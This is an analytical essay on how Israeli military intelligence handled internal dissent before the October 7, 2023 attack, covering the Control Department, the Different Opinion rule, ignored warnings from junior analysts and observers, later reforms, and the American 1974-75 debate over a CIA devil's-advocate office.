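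The Shin Bet had got Israeli SIM cards into the phones of Hamas's commando force, and that night many of the cards became active. Ilnai (2026), in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*, describes what followed, using sources close to the chief of staff, Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, and officers who knew the raw material of the unpublished investigations. At 3:20 a.m. Halevi's bureau chief phoned him at home to report suspicious signs, but added that all intelligence officials were "unanimous" that Hamas was in its routine mode.

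Halevi was not entirely reassured. He wrote himself a note not to assume that this was nothing, and at 3:30 he held a conference call. Finkelman, who two weeks earlier had asked for the assessment to be re-examined, did most of the talking. He described the worrying and calming signs, and said that everyone he had consulted put the likelihood of an attack in the coming hours very low, almost zero.

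None of the five people Ilnai lists on the call was from the Control Department. The bureau chief was probably speaking of the officials who had looked at that night's signs, and they may well have agreed about those signs. But the word had a wider meaning to Halevi, who was deciding whether to alert the army. According to the officer, a written disagreement about Hamas's intentions had stood since September 21. Nothing in Ilnai's account of the night suggests that anyone reminded Halevi of it.

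Halevi asked for ground forces at a beach and at the mouth of a tunnel, where he feared an infiltration. He did not imagine a mass invasion. The officers also wanted to avoid any visible alert, because it might have revealed to Hamas that Israel was watching the SIM cards. Neither place received the added forces he had asked for.

Kuperwasser uses a small calculation to show the risk that "unanimous" concealed. Suppose the analysts had seen a 30% chance that the signs pointed to a limited ground attack, and a 30% chance that such an attack would come immediately if Hamas was planning one. The chance of an attack within hours would then have been 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. An analyst who thought both unlikely should still have warned the chief of staff of a nearly one-in-ten chance of attack.

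The figures are his own illustration, made up after the event. The reasoning holds for a wide range of figures, though, because missing an attack would have been so much worse than raising a needless alert, which would have put a source at risk and disrupted some people's sleep. A dissenter only had to keep the estimated chance of an attack from falling to almost zero, not persuade anyone that Hamas was about to attack.

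### Did the office fail, or did its readers?

In another chapter published by Maarachot, the historian Uri Bar-Joseph compares the surprises of 1973 and 2023 and concludes that the mechanisms for control and doubt inside the research bodies failed both times. A good deal of evidence about the Control Department supports this. Its head began the reported series of warnings only sixteen days before the attack. He disputed the assessment of what Hamas wanted but, as far as the published summary shows, not the assessment of what it could do. His office also lacked the standing to get the re-examination that a major general asked for.

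Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, observes that in 2023, unlike in 1973, no senior figure had spent months promoting an alternative view. The officer's letter doesn't contradict this, because the warnings lasted only a week against a belief that had lasted several years, and an argument about Saudi diplomacy could have been made well before late September.

The other reading is that the fault lay with the office's readers rather than the office itself. Jones and Geist Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, argue that contrary assessments never had enough influence to change assumptions that matched the fixed priorities of the prime minister's office. They describe a policy of containing Hamas in Gaza while keeping the Palestinian Authority weak, though Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu denies having had such a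 strategy. Their evidence comes mainly from junior analysts, border observers and the heads of the services, so it supports this reading only by analogy.

Kuperwasser had a similar experience as an outsider. In June 2023 he published a paper urging Israel to demilitarize Gaza despite the heavy cost. When he presented the argument to decision-makers, they told him that every professional was convinced Hamas was deterred. Leaders who have heard that for months will tend to dismiss one dissenting note as eccentric.

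They also had many other warnings to consider. The head of the Shin Bet had written to Netanyahu in July that war was becoming more likely, and Saar had sent his letters. According to Jones and Geist Pinfold, Netanyahu and his associates dismissed such warnings as scaremongering. Another paper that predicted trouble soon but gave no date or method was easy to dismiss too.

Readers could reasonably refuse to mobilize reserves on the strength of the September notes, but much smaller steps were available. Someone could have asked what Hamas would do if it did want a confrontation, and had an officer collect everything Israel knew about its plans. That search might well have turned up Jericho Wall. Someone could also have ordered more intelligence collection on Gaza. Roll reports that Southern Command's intelligence officer had complained in May that Unit 8200, Aman's signals intelligence unit,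 was putting too little effort there, and that nobody had fixed the problem. The army could also have reconsidered its deployment, which by Jones and Geist Pinfold's count left two battalions around Gaza and 32 in the West Bank.

The vagueness of the notes is therefore a weak excuse for ignoring them. It was a reason to ask their author for clarification, and a useful warning system has to ensure that someone does. By the officer's account, he recorded the warning and sent it to the decision-makers, which satisfies the first two questions. The warning seems to have failed the other three. The closest thing to a reasoned answer was the Palestinian section's review, which Aman addressed to Finkelman.

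The office's rights got the warning that far but no further. The paper would also have been harder to ignore if the office had combined its argument about motive with the evidence of Hamas's plan and rehearsal. Readers would then have had to explain why Hamas was practicing an invasion it did not want to carry out. Junior analysts had already seen much of the evidence about the plan and rehearsal, but they lacked the office's access to leaders.

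### Forecasts that nobody leaks

The September warnings are famous because Hamas attacked. If it hadn't, the officer would have had no reason to write his letter and Channel 12 would have had no story. The public record of any devil's-advocate office will tend to include its successes and the disasters it nearly prevented, but few of its ordinary mistakes.

This makes it hard to know how seriously a reader should have taken the notes at the time. Hamas stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that the office had predicted each time that Hamas would join in. It would have been wrong twice, probably without anyone outside the system hearing about it, and by September its readers would have had a good reason to discount its warnings. If instead it had rarely written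 about Gaza, two notes in six days should have caught their attention. The public evidence doesn't show which history they had in mind.

The same caution applies to the surprises of 2000 and 2006. Someone who searches the archives for papers that foresaw a known event will find the ones that were right. To judge the office, a reviewer would need to select papers without knowing the outcomes, then count how many were right and how many were wrong.

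Counting how many warnings came true can mislead, because a warning can prevent the event it predicts. According to some Israeli press accounts, Hamas first planned its assault for the eve of Passover in April 2023 but called it off after noticing changes in the army's deployment, and the army recorded the episode as a false alarm. If that is what happened, the army mistook a successful warning for an error, which made the next warning less believable. The alert of spring 1973 had similarly weakened the credibility of warnings before the October war.

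An internal register could deal with part of this by listing every dissenting paper, when it went out, what it predicted and by when, how the analysts answered, and what happened. It would separately categorize cases in which Israel acted and the danger did not arrive, so that nobody automatically counted them as errors. Inspectors with clearance could read the register without making it public.

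### Inquiries and reforms

In February 2025 the IDF published findings from its internal review. As Roll summarizes them, Aman believed that Hamas was deterred and that its leader, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet, and this kept officers from interpreting Hamas's preparations correctly. They had contradictory information, some of it received in the last hours before the attack, but did not use it to challenge their assumptions. Roll's summary doesn't mention the Control Department.

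An inquiry limited to Aman could establish that the office sent its notes, but it would have trouble finding out what happened to them in ministers' offices. A state commission with wide powers could ask who received the notes and what they did with them. As of June 2025, the government had been reluctant to appoint one. In May 2025, the State Comptroller, who audits the government, insisted in a letter to military defense lawyers on examining the conduct of the civilian, political and military levels.

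All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures* describes the clearest changes to the office itself, based on an Army Radio report. Aman is expanding the office well beyond the two officers it had on October 7, extending its authority from the Research Division to every Aman unit, and raising the post of its head to brigadier general.

The wider authority addresses a defect from 2023, when the office had no authority to challenge the work of the units that held the most alarming material. A larger staff might have connected that material to the argument about Saudi Arabia. The rank matters too, because Saar was a brigadier general when he ran the Research Division, and army officers find it easier to disagree with an equal.

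None of the reported changes requires anyone to answer the office in writing, or requires Aman to send a request like Finkelman's to someone other than the author of the disputed assessment. Even with more people, a higher rank and better papers, the office could have the same experience it had in September.

Kuperwasser would first have analysts explain in every assessment how they reached their conclusion, what still bothers them about it, and how likely the alternatives are. He also wants stronger review within each agency and across the intelligence community, and he suggests using AI tools to search an agency's records for reports that contradict its assumptions. He thinks such a tool would probably have forced analysts to deal with Jericho Wall. It would at least have helped with the failure of memory, though the people who knew about the plan had explained it away.

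Accounts from July 2026 emphasize other changes. *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* (Ben Kimon, 2026) describes forward intelligence centers among combat forces and twice as many intelligence officers in each battalion. An Israel National News article adds that Aman wants humility, constant skepticism and a willingness to listen to junior soldiers who challenge prevailing assumptions, but it doesn't mention the Control Department. Humility would have helped in 2023, but it is hard to audit, while an auditor can check whether a dissenting note received an answer.

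By contrast, the Shin Bet's own inquiry recommended that the agency concentrate on counterterrorism and leave warnings about military or semi-military forces to the army, Lawfare reports. This would clear up the confusion of five bodies sharing one task, but it would also restore some of the army's monopoly that the Agranat Commission blamed in 1974.

Tamir (2026), in *Principles and Reforms for Israel's Intelligence Community*, points out that Israel still has no civilian body to give political leaders a second opinion on the military's assessments, and proposes creating one. Its staff would not depend on the trust of Aman's director, but they could still rely on the same information as Aman and make the same mistakes, as the five bodies did in 2023.

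Tamir also proposes that Israel base its readiness more on what an enemy can do and less on judgments about what it intends. Under that rule, the size of Hamas's force and its distance from the border would have determined how many troops Israel stationed opposite it. The dispute between the Control Department and the Research Division would still have been worth having, but the safety of the border towns would have depended less on its outcome. The rule would require a larger army on permanent alert, which Israel had avoided since its early years by relying on intelligence warning.

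## The individual officer's right and duty to file a minority view

The people who had watched Hamas rehearse its invasion worked outside the Control Department, mostly in junior posts. A separate Aman rule, also dating from the aftermath of 1973, allowed anyone who disagreed with an assessment to write down their disagreement and send it to the assessment's readers without first convincing a superior. These dissenters believe what they write, so readers have less excuse for treating it as an exercise.

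### A way around the next person up

Aman's analysts normally argue over an assessment while their department is drafting it, and the department works their opinions into the official text. An analyst who still disagrees can criticize the department's conclusions in a memo called a "Different Opinion", which circulates like any other assessment. The analyst may also take the matter straight to Aman's director.

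In 2007 Kuperwasser described the memo as an option open to any analyst, and wrote that senior officers did not criticize those who used it. In 2025 he described it as an obligation on everyone whose view differed from Aman's. He adds that people in Unit 8200 called it the "personal duty to warn". Both a right and a duty protect someone who has already decided to speak, but a duty also gives a hesitant junior something to tell an annoyed commander. Somebody has to notice when people neglect a duty, however, and Kuperwasser describes no such check.

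Aman adopted the rule because of Lieutenant Siman-Tov, whose superior had held back his two papers. Under the rule, Aman's leaders would have received his argument several days before the war, as would the senior analysts in the Research Division who were coming to the same conclusion. Knowing that an officer following the Egyptian units from Southern Command agreed with them might have made it easier for those analysts to speak up.

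People hardly ever used the procedure. Kuperwasser noted this in 2007, soon after finishing five years as head of the Research Division, and suggested a harmless reason, that the analysts' views might already be in the official assessment. He described a culture of openness with the slogan "Freedom of opinion, discipline in action". In a much more critical account in 2025, he writes that people had made minimal use of the procedure, that nobody published a Different Opinion on the eve of October 7, and that the system firmly suppressed intelligence people who dared to voice another view.

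The culture may have deteriorated in between. The head of the division may also have been badly placed to see the problem, since he was one of the people analysts would have been afraid of. The number of memos can't settle this, because a contented staff and a frightened one would both write very few.

### V. and the border observers

V., a career noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, is the best known of those who warned about Gaza without using the procedure. *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) reports that she wrote three warnings to her superiors over six months about exercises in which Hamas simulated raids on civilian and military targets.

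*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) gives more detail, drawn largely from press reports. In July 2023 V. reported that several battalions of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, were training twice a week, apparently to seize kibbutzim across the border. She said they were preparing for the real thing, and several colleagues agreed.

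In late September or early October she wrote to the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division and other senior intelligence officers. She argued that the training showed Hamas had forces who had practiced Jericho Wall and could carry it out when ordered. She wrote that "the hour is ripe to warn the nation" and compared her email to a blast on the shofar, the ram's horn that the lookout in the Book of Ezekiel blows to warn of an approaching army.

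A lieutenant colonel answered one of her warnings, apparently the July one, by saying that it sounded imaginary to him. According to *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures* (Swan, 2026), the officer accused of this reply was the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, whom the army identifies only as Lieutenant Colonel Aleph. The army discharged him in 2026, after judges ruled that it had followed a lawful process. He can still appeal.

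The soldiers who kept watch on the Gaza border, nearly all of them young women, saw the same preparations from closer. Hanauer and Connell list what the soldiers reported in the weeks before the attack: fighters in Nukhba uniforms drilling almost daily, practice assaults on replicas of kibbutzim and a tank, drones flying along the fence, and signs that Hamas knew where the cameras were. Their superiors threatened them with punishment instead of listening.

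In Stanford CDDRL's *Yossi Melman on Israeli Intelligence*, the Israeli journalist says commanders told the observers to report only what they saw, not what they thought it meant. That instruction may matter more than the threats, because in practice it put the observers outside the Different Opinion rule. They could not dispute an interpretation if they were not allowed to have their own. Unit 8200 had a milder version of the problem. Since the attack, its defenders have argued that its job is to collect data and that the Research Division was responsible for deciding whether war was coming.

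Hanauer and Connell, like several surviving observers, also think that officers discounted these reports because women wrote them. The observers' job had such low status that more than 100 conscripts refused it even when that meant prison. Because the observers were women of low rank in a low-status job, it is hard to say how much each factor contributed. Siman-Tov was a man and an officer, and his superior ignored him as well.

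### How high did V.'s warning go?

The accounts broadly agree that V.'s emails went no further than the intelligence staffs facing Gaza. Ynetnews' *New revelations on Oct. 7 failures show incorrect assessments*, published in late November 2023, reports that they stopped at the Gaza Division and Southern Command. Hanauer and Connell likewise find that her warnings never got past mid-level officials. Kuperwasser blames this on the narrow distribution she chose.

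Some accused Major General Haliva, Aman's director, of receiving V.'s analysis and dismissing it. He visited her unit three days before the attack, while she was away. Another noncommissioned officer says he accompanied Haliva, told him he was worried about a possible Hamas raid on the border communities, and mentioned V.'s concern. Haliva, the head of the Research Division, and the commander of Unit 8200 all say they never received the analysis. The written summary of the visit does not mention her scenario. It records that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader, did not intend to escalate and had ordered calm.

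Both sides could be telling the truth, because a remark to a visiting general leaves no document and whoever wrote the summary could have left it out. Both sides also had obvious reasons to remember the visit as they did. The safest reading is that a written warning reached the division and the command, and that Haliva heard at most a passing mention of it.

Ynetnews, which largely follows the senior officers' version, argues that a documented warning could not have reached Haliva without going through other officers. That may well be how Aman worked in 2023, but Aman had created the Different Opinion rule so that a warning could bypass those officers.

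V. did get an answer. A senior officer in the division told Ynetnews that V. had understood that the training had become concrete, but that this was not yet a warning of war. A senior intelligence officer claimed to have investigated her material thoroughly. These statements offer some justification, but they come from the people whose judgment she was questioning, and they became public only after the attack.

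Israeli leaders have defended themselves by saying that nobody warned them of an imminent planned invasion. Harding calls that an impossibly high standard for any intelligence service. It is also the wrong test for a Different Opinion, whose author only has to disagree with something Aman has asserted. For example, an officer could have disputed Aman's annual assessment for 2024, compiled before the attack, which held that the Palestinians would not be the cause of a war on several fronts.

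### Would a formal paper have helped?

Kuperwasser believes that if V. and the others had used the procedure, their message would have reached senior officials and forced them to deal with it. The message would very plausibly have reached them, but it is doubtful that it would have forced them to deal with it, because the Control Department's notes reportedly reached senior levels that September and nobody is known to have dealt with them.

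According to Hanauer and Connell, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer had also briefed senior officers on the invasion plan in July 2022, describing such an invasion as the gravest threat facing the forces defending Israel. The senior officers considered Hamas incapable of carrying it out and took no action.

Despite this history, a formal paper from V. would probably have improved the odds, though nobody can estimate by how much. She had new evidence on exactly the point that had led others to dismiss the plan, because she could describe battalions practicing it twice a week. Her July warning also left more than two months to order more intelligence collection or move troops.

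A written dissent would have come too late on the night before the attack. A young soldier in the Gaza Division's intelligence headquarters, identified as R., became convinced that Hamas was about to attack, stayed at his post and tried to persuade his commanders to prepare. The relevant officers were told to go back to sleep, according to a column by Nadav Eyal that Israel National News summarizes. The day before the attack, staff at Unit 8200 received an alert that a major weapons component had been activated in northern Gaza. They forwarded it by email instead of telephoning, although it was the eve of a holiday, Israel National News reports, citing Channel 12. This was a failure of delivery that a phone call could have remedied, rather than a suppressed dissent.

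### Why people don't use a right to dissent

Sarit Shapira, who headed Aman's behavioral sciences staff until mid-2023, gives the fullest account of why people there kept quiet, in a chapter published by Maarachot. She draws on her own years there and on interviews with six retired officers ranked lieutenant colonel or above. In principle, everyone in Aman was obliged to speak up, whatever their rank, and Siman-Tov symbolized this ideal. In practice, she argues, the aggressiveness that served Aman well against its enemies had spread to its own meetings, where people held back for fear of rejection and ridicule.

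Career concerns may also have discouraged dissent. Under a system the army introduced in 2016, an officer who did not make lieutenant colonel could be out of the army at about 35. Officers approaching that point depended heavily on their commanders' opinion of them, and Shapira supposes that they would think twice before contradicting those commanders. The effect of the promotion rules on what anyone said about Hamas is her inference. JISS's *Military Commanders Require Civil Courage*, an opinion piece by two reserve officers, likewise argues that dissent can hurt a career anywhere in the army because superiors decide on promotions.

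The career explanation does not fit 2023 neatly. V. was a noncommissioned officer and the observers were conscripts, so none of them was competing to become a lieutenant colonel, and they all spoke up. The career pressure would have fallen on the officers above them, who had to decide whether to pass on an unwelcome report. If Shapira is right, competition for promotion may have done more to keep warnings from reaching senior commanders than to keep people from raising them.

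Her chapter also suggests why Aman's leaders missed the problem. They had noticed that officers were less willing to voice unpopular opinions, but thought this applied only to questions about how the organization was run, and assumed that everyone spoke bluntly on professional matters. Aman's director invited lieutenant colonels and colonels to write to him personally about organizational problems, and regularly met young officers to hear their views. Many officers were still not eager to speak, so access to the director evidently wasn't enough, even on subjects less delicate than whether his assessment of an enemy was wrong.

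Some people may have thought they had already done their duty. V. had written more than once to officers responsible for Gaza and had received a reply. To her, a special document might have looked like a formality. The same thought could explain an episode on October 1, when a junior intelligence officer in the Gaza Division came across a Unit 8200 report on a Hamas exercise. The report described plans to take 200 to 250 hostages. According to army sources whom Harding cites from the broadcaster Kan, the officer recognized its significance but discussed it only with more junior people. Nobody has published the officer's reasons, so fear is as plausible an explanation as complacency. People in Unit 8200 say instead that they flagged the report to senior officers, who ignored it.

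Others may not have known that the procedure existed, though the evidence for this is indirect. The JISS article, written by two officers, calls for the army to create formal channels for dissent and does not mention that Aman had one. When a rule has been used only a handful of times in decades, people can easily remember the story of a brave lieutenant in 1973 but not how to use the rule themselves. It is not established whether V. knew about the procedure.

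Secrecy is another reason to keep a warning within a small circle. Shapira describes meetings where some participants had to leave the room during discussion of especially sensitive material, partly to protect sources and partly, she suspects, as a mark of status. Someone whose disagreement rests on such material can't simply send it to everyone who reads Aman's assessments. Kuperwasser documents that V. wrote to only a few people, but he doesn't explain why. The reason may have been caution about sources, habit, or a belief that she was writing to the right people.

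### The reservists' letter

After the attack, dozens of active Aman reservists, including lieutenant colonels, wrote to the State Comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, and asked for a meeting. Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* quotes their complaint that "no structured system has been established to ensure dissenting voices are heard". They wanted a critical oversight body within the army to allow open discussion of intelligence. Englman's office confirmed receiving the letter and promised to handle it under its usual procedures.

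The letter can be dated only roughly, to November 2024 or later, more than a year into the war. The reservists discuss the "Classified Documents Affair", which became public that month, and they wrote while one of the suspects, the noncommissioned officer Ari Rosenfeld, was still in detention.

Taken literally, their complaint leaves out the Different Opinion rule, which had existed for decades. They may have meant that nobody had built anything new, or that the old rule was no longer followed in practice. Either way, serving members of Aman, some fairly senior, did not regard the rule as a working system. That is stronger evidence of its decay than the absence of memos, since these people had something to say.

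The affair illustrates what can happen when people lose faith in the official route. Intelligence personnel leaked classified findings to people close to Prime Minister Netanyahu. The reservists said that the suspects were frustrated by resistance inside Aman and acted from a sense of duty, and called their treatment disproportionate. Even on that sympathetic account, a leak is a poor substitute for a Different Opinion, because it reaches only the readers the leaker picks and gives analysts who disagree no chance to reply.

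Kuperwasser wrote in 2025 that Aman and the Shin Bet had since begun to strengthen their internal review, and the expansion of the Control Department partly provides the oversight body the reservists wanted. The department could also help someone in V.'s position if she could take her emails there and have its staff forward them under her name. It is unclear from the reported changes whether a sergeant in Unit 8200 can do this.

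## Why American intelligence managers declined to create such an office in 1975

The war of October 1973 surprised American intelligence too. On October 4, two days before the attack, the agencies still judged major fighting unlikely in the immediate future in their joint watch report. William Colby, who had been Director of Central Intelligence for about a month, ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies. On October 27 he wrote to the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, acknowledging Kissinger's point that the agencies had failed less at finding facts than at interpreting them. Colby concluded that the analytical process needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus".

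Israel responded to the same war by setting up the Control Department. The American proposal went through sixteen months of study and then disappeared from the record. In *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, Marchio, who spent years evaluating analysis for the Director of National Intelligence, traces the proposal through declassified memos.

### A study of whether the idea could work

In December 1973 Colby's staff put recommendations to the United States Intelligence Board, on which the agencies were represented. One was to create a "challenge mechanism" outside the intelligence community. The covering memo said that everyone wanted such a mechanism but predicted a quarrel over the details.

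Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, who ran the staff, started experimenting at once. In January 1974 he had one of his officers play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and by November the staff had tried the role three times. Graham was most interested in estimates that had "passed unanimously year after year". He suggested that someone could write an artificial dissent to those estimates and attach it as a clearly labeled annex.

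He assigned the full study to the Product Review Division, which judged the quality of finished intelligence. The study was due in June and came out in November. To find out whether the idea was practical, the division interviewed current and former heads of the offices that produced intelligence, as well as the National Intelligence Officers (NIOs), senior officials who oversaw the national estimates. These people knew the work, and no scheme could succeed without them, but a challenger would be questioning their work.

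The division thought the need for a devil's advocate might have grown after Colby replaced the Board of National Estimates with National Intelligence Officers (NIOs). The Board had reviewed every estimate, and one or more of its members would in effect act as devil's advocate. The NIOs had no dedicated drafting staff and depended on analysts who mostly wrote about the day's events.

### The managers' objections

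Some managers objected to the role itself, arguing that a devil's advocate takes more and more extreme positions, partly because he and everyone else know he is acting. This is a reasonable worry about someone ordered to argue the opposite view, but it applies much less to a shadow assessment like the Control Department's, where the dissent is authentic.

The managers had in mind George Ball, the under secretary of state who argued against President Lyndon Johnson's policy in Vietnam. A former head of CIA analysis allowed that the role of devil's advocate might work once, as it had with Ball, but not in general. In fact, senior officials repeatedly dismissed Ball's arguments. Ball also sincerely opposed the war, so his case is weak evidence about the effects of arguing a position one doesn't hold. If anything, it suggests that a sincere opponent can be easier to dismiss once people think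 of him as the devil's advocate.

Managers also complained that policymakers could do nothing with an objection nobody vouched for. One NIO asked whether he was supposed to "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it". George Carver, who headed the NIOs, thought such an objection would confuse policymakers. These complaints are true of a bare contrary opinion, but an objection nobody endorses can still be useful if it points to a fact worth checking or an easy precaution, such as switching on the Hanit's missile defenses.

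Kissinger, the most important policymaker, had also asked for something like this office. In June 1973 he told Colby that analysts should bring out alternative interpretations and that he did not want consensus language. A CIA study of the estimates in 1977 found that many readers wanted "all the informed views they could get", though the managers could fairly have replied that an invented dissent is not an informed view.

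Carver set out his own case in a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it is rash to assume they are "invariably wrong" and that doing so shows little confidence in the analysts. He was surely right that most agreed estimates hold up, so someone who always argues the opposite will usually be mistaken. But checking the majority view doesn't require assuming it is wrong. If analysts are right nineteen times out of twenty and the remaining error means an unforeseen war, it can be worth testing all twenty estimates. Readers may stop listening after a dozen mistaken challenges, which is a reason to choose the subjects carefully. Carver conceded that papers needed particular care when they had almost unanimous support or when an error could be disastrous.

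The most widely supported objection was that disagreement belonged in normal drafting. On this view, analysts, branch chiefs and colleagues in other agencies should question judgments at every step, and a separate group would step in too late and know too little. Arguing early does take less effort, and the people involved know more. But the agencies were already supposed to work this way in October 1973, and the results did not improve while the study was under way. American intelligence gave no warning before India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. In July a Greek-sponsored coup in Cyprus led to a Turkish invasion, and the official post-mortem criticized the agencies for failing to foresee critical events as the evidence mounted. It partly blamed a familiar bias, the belief that reason will prevail, and recommended a system of devil's advocacy.

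Normal drafting can also remove disagreement from a text. A CIA background paper from the period called the joint warning reports bland because compromise language covered major differences between agencies. People who have to get a text agreed have a motive to soften disputes, and further review by people with the same motive won't necessarily restore the disagreement.

The managers also had practical objections. Papers for the National Security Council had very tight deadlines, and some papers weren't suited to this kind of challenge. Both are good reasons to challenge only some papers.

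### The weaker the option, the warmer the welcome

Most of the people it interviewed opposed the idea, but the division listed many ways to carry it out. The smallest options were to appoint a challenger for a single paper or to use consultants occasionally. A panel of "three or four very impressive and knowledgeable figures" would have been more ambitious. Existing bodies, such as the NIOs or the division itself, could also have done the job. The largest option was a new office as big as the whole NIO structure.

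The division then observed that the options "least likely to have a real impact" on the analysts were generally the ones their managers found most acceptable. This is to be expected if a challenge works by making the people who wrote an assessment do something they would rather not do. A reformer who seeks the design those people support most will therefore tend to get one that changes little.

Managers' opposition doesn't prove that a design is good, though. They might resist a large office because it would take their best analysts. The division also noted that managers were prepared to work with the options they accepted, which matters because a challenger isn't much use if nobody will talk to them. Still, the finding is a reason to ask what managers would have to do differently under a proposal they like.

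The study ended with a remark from a supporter of the idea that the institution mattered less than the "philosophy in producing substantive intelligence". Opponents also agreed with this remark, which did not commit anyone to any action.

### A memo that anyone could write

The sharpest reply came eight days after the study, in CIA's *Challenge Mechanism* (1974). Marchio attributes this memo to Richard Shryock, the division's chief, though the names are redacted in the released copy and the only title shown is deputy chief. Shryock called the managers' comments persuasive "and a little frightening". He wrote that they seemed to believe the producer of intelligence was almost always right and should be left alone.

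Shryock thought the study had mistaken the purpose of a challenge, which was to help the analyst. Getting dissent to the policymaker was a separate problem. Post-mortems had found that analysts discounted information that contradicted long-held convictions, that individual doubts disappeared into the collective view, and that analysts followed daily reports so closely that they missed the larger picture. A rival team with the same knowledge, background and access would have the same weaknesses. Shryock wanted people who knew the subject but took no part in the current work, such as old China hands, former Kremlinologists or a young case officer just back from abroad.

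Any of them who thought a paper seriously wrong or weak could write a "challenge" memorandum and send it to whoever was responsible for the paper. Colby would only have to announce the practice. The scheme would avoid most of the managers' objections. Challengers would mean what they wrote, so policymakers would not receive arguments nobody believed, and nobody would have to presume the majority wrong.

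But the analyst "would be under no obligation to modify his views", and Shryock did not ask for a reply either. He trusted that a good memo would be taken seriously. Like Aman's little-used Different Opinion document, the scheme depended on volunteers. It was weaker than Aman's in one respect, because the memo went only to the producer of the disputed paper, who could ignore it. Requiring the producer to answer in writing would have added little work.

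### Wilson's three triggers

Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, sent Colby a compromise in February 1975. Wilson liked the idea of regular challenge but saw pitfalls in a separate institution, so he proposed relying on the NIOs instead. They would ensure that each estimate represented minority views. They would also report to Colby or the Intelligence Board on the main disputes and on how far they and their committees had considered contrary opinions.

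For some papers Carver, as head of the NIOs, would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate. This would normally happen only when an interagency paper met at least one of three conditions:

- it was of unusual significance to American interests and policies
- it contained clearly controversial judgments
- it made estimates that, if wrong, would probably have very important adverse effects on American attitudes and policies

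The advocate would work on the paper from beginning to end, seeking out real dissenters as well as devising his own arguments. When a mistake could do very serious damage, he and the NIO would also report in writing to Colby or the Board. This would have required the official responsible for the estimate to account for how he had treated the opposing case, which the Control Department's rights do not.

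The condition about the harm from a mistake is the best of the three, because it can apply even when no one has doubts. An interagency paper on the chance of an Egyptian attack would have met it in 1973, however confident the analysts were. The condition about controversy is much less useful, because a controversial paper already has critics. Unanimity was not one of the conditions, although Graham had worried most about unanimous estimates and Carver had admitted that they needed care.

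Two other weaknesses might have mattered more. The scheme covered interagency papers during drafting, so it would probably have missed the short daily reports in which analysts explained away the last signs of war. It also left the appointment to Carver, though his own officers oversaw the estimates and he had just told Wilson that an elaborate, formal mechanism was not the best way to tackle the problem.

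Marchio found no record that Colby made a decision on the proposal or that the Board took it up again. Colby may have let the NIOs adopt parts of it informally. Without a decision, the existing arrangements continued, so the managers never had to defeat the proposal.

### Team B, the review panel and the Red Cell

The best-known American experiment in competing analysis began separately. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board asked for a rival assessment of Soviet strategic weapons. Colby put off the request, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976. The analysts already working on the annual estimate became Team A. Bush and a committee of the advisory board chose three B teams to study Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic objectives.

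The teams on air defenses and missile accuracy worked constructively and without publicity. The team on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long polemic meant to discredit the Team A analysts, and it promptly leaked. Richards Heuer, a leading writer on analytic methods, later said the name brought to mind "predictable failure and entrenched warfare". The questions probably explain part of the difference, since rival teams can use technical data to argue about a missile's accuracy more easily than about what Moscow ultimately wants. Managers in 1974 had feared that role-playing would drive people to extremes, but the Pipes team seems to have taken an extreme position out of conviction.

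In the late 1970s the CIA's director created what became the Senior Review Panel, originally three experienced outsiders who criticized major papers and suggested other conclusions. In 1982, eight years after Graham's staff had run three trials of devil's advocacy, the panel was asked about using the technique more systematically. It saw real value in the technique despite a mixed record, and recommended trying it on "one or at most two subjects".

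The CIA finally set up a standing unit, the Red Cell, within days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its papers were "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment", which addressed the complaint that nobody vouches for a devil's advocate's conclusions. But the Red Cell was already operating when the intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2005 the presidential commission on that failure called for formal contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome" and warned against repeating Team B's flaw of challenging estimates only from a harder line.

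It isn't publicly clear whether the Red Cell still operates in 2026. Marchio, writing that spring, refers to its "standup and success" and doesn't mention a closure.

### The legal duty in 2026

The duty to carry out alternative analysis still stands, and has its own section in the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004). A companion provision, the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, requires the Director of National Intelligence to name a reviewer who takes no part in producing the analysis. The reviewer examines finished work on topics chosen each year and should consider whether it includes alternative analyses "where appropriate". The director's office also maintains a 2007 directive on analytic standards, which the director approved again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

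This is closer to an audit than to Colby's automatic challenge, because it comes after publication and the phrase "where appropriate" gives analysts wide discretion. Its effect on their work is hard to measure. Heuer said in 2009 that even the National Intelligence Council, the senior body that writes the estimates, used structured techniques for testing assumptions only as an exception. In 2016 the RAND Corporation reported that use of these techniques had greatly increased, but that most agencies did not systematically track it.

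The managers of 1974 argued mostly about whether a challenger would bother analysts, while *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) is about pressure from above. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, recounts how the National Intelligence Council concluded in 2025 that Venezuela's government had not directed the gang Tren de Aragua to enter the United States, which undercut the Trump administration's case in court. The acting chair refused to "rethink" the finding, and the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, removed him. A procedure for minority opinions would not have protected him, because the unwelcome view was the council's own consensus.

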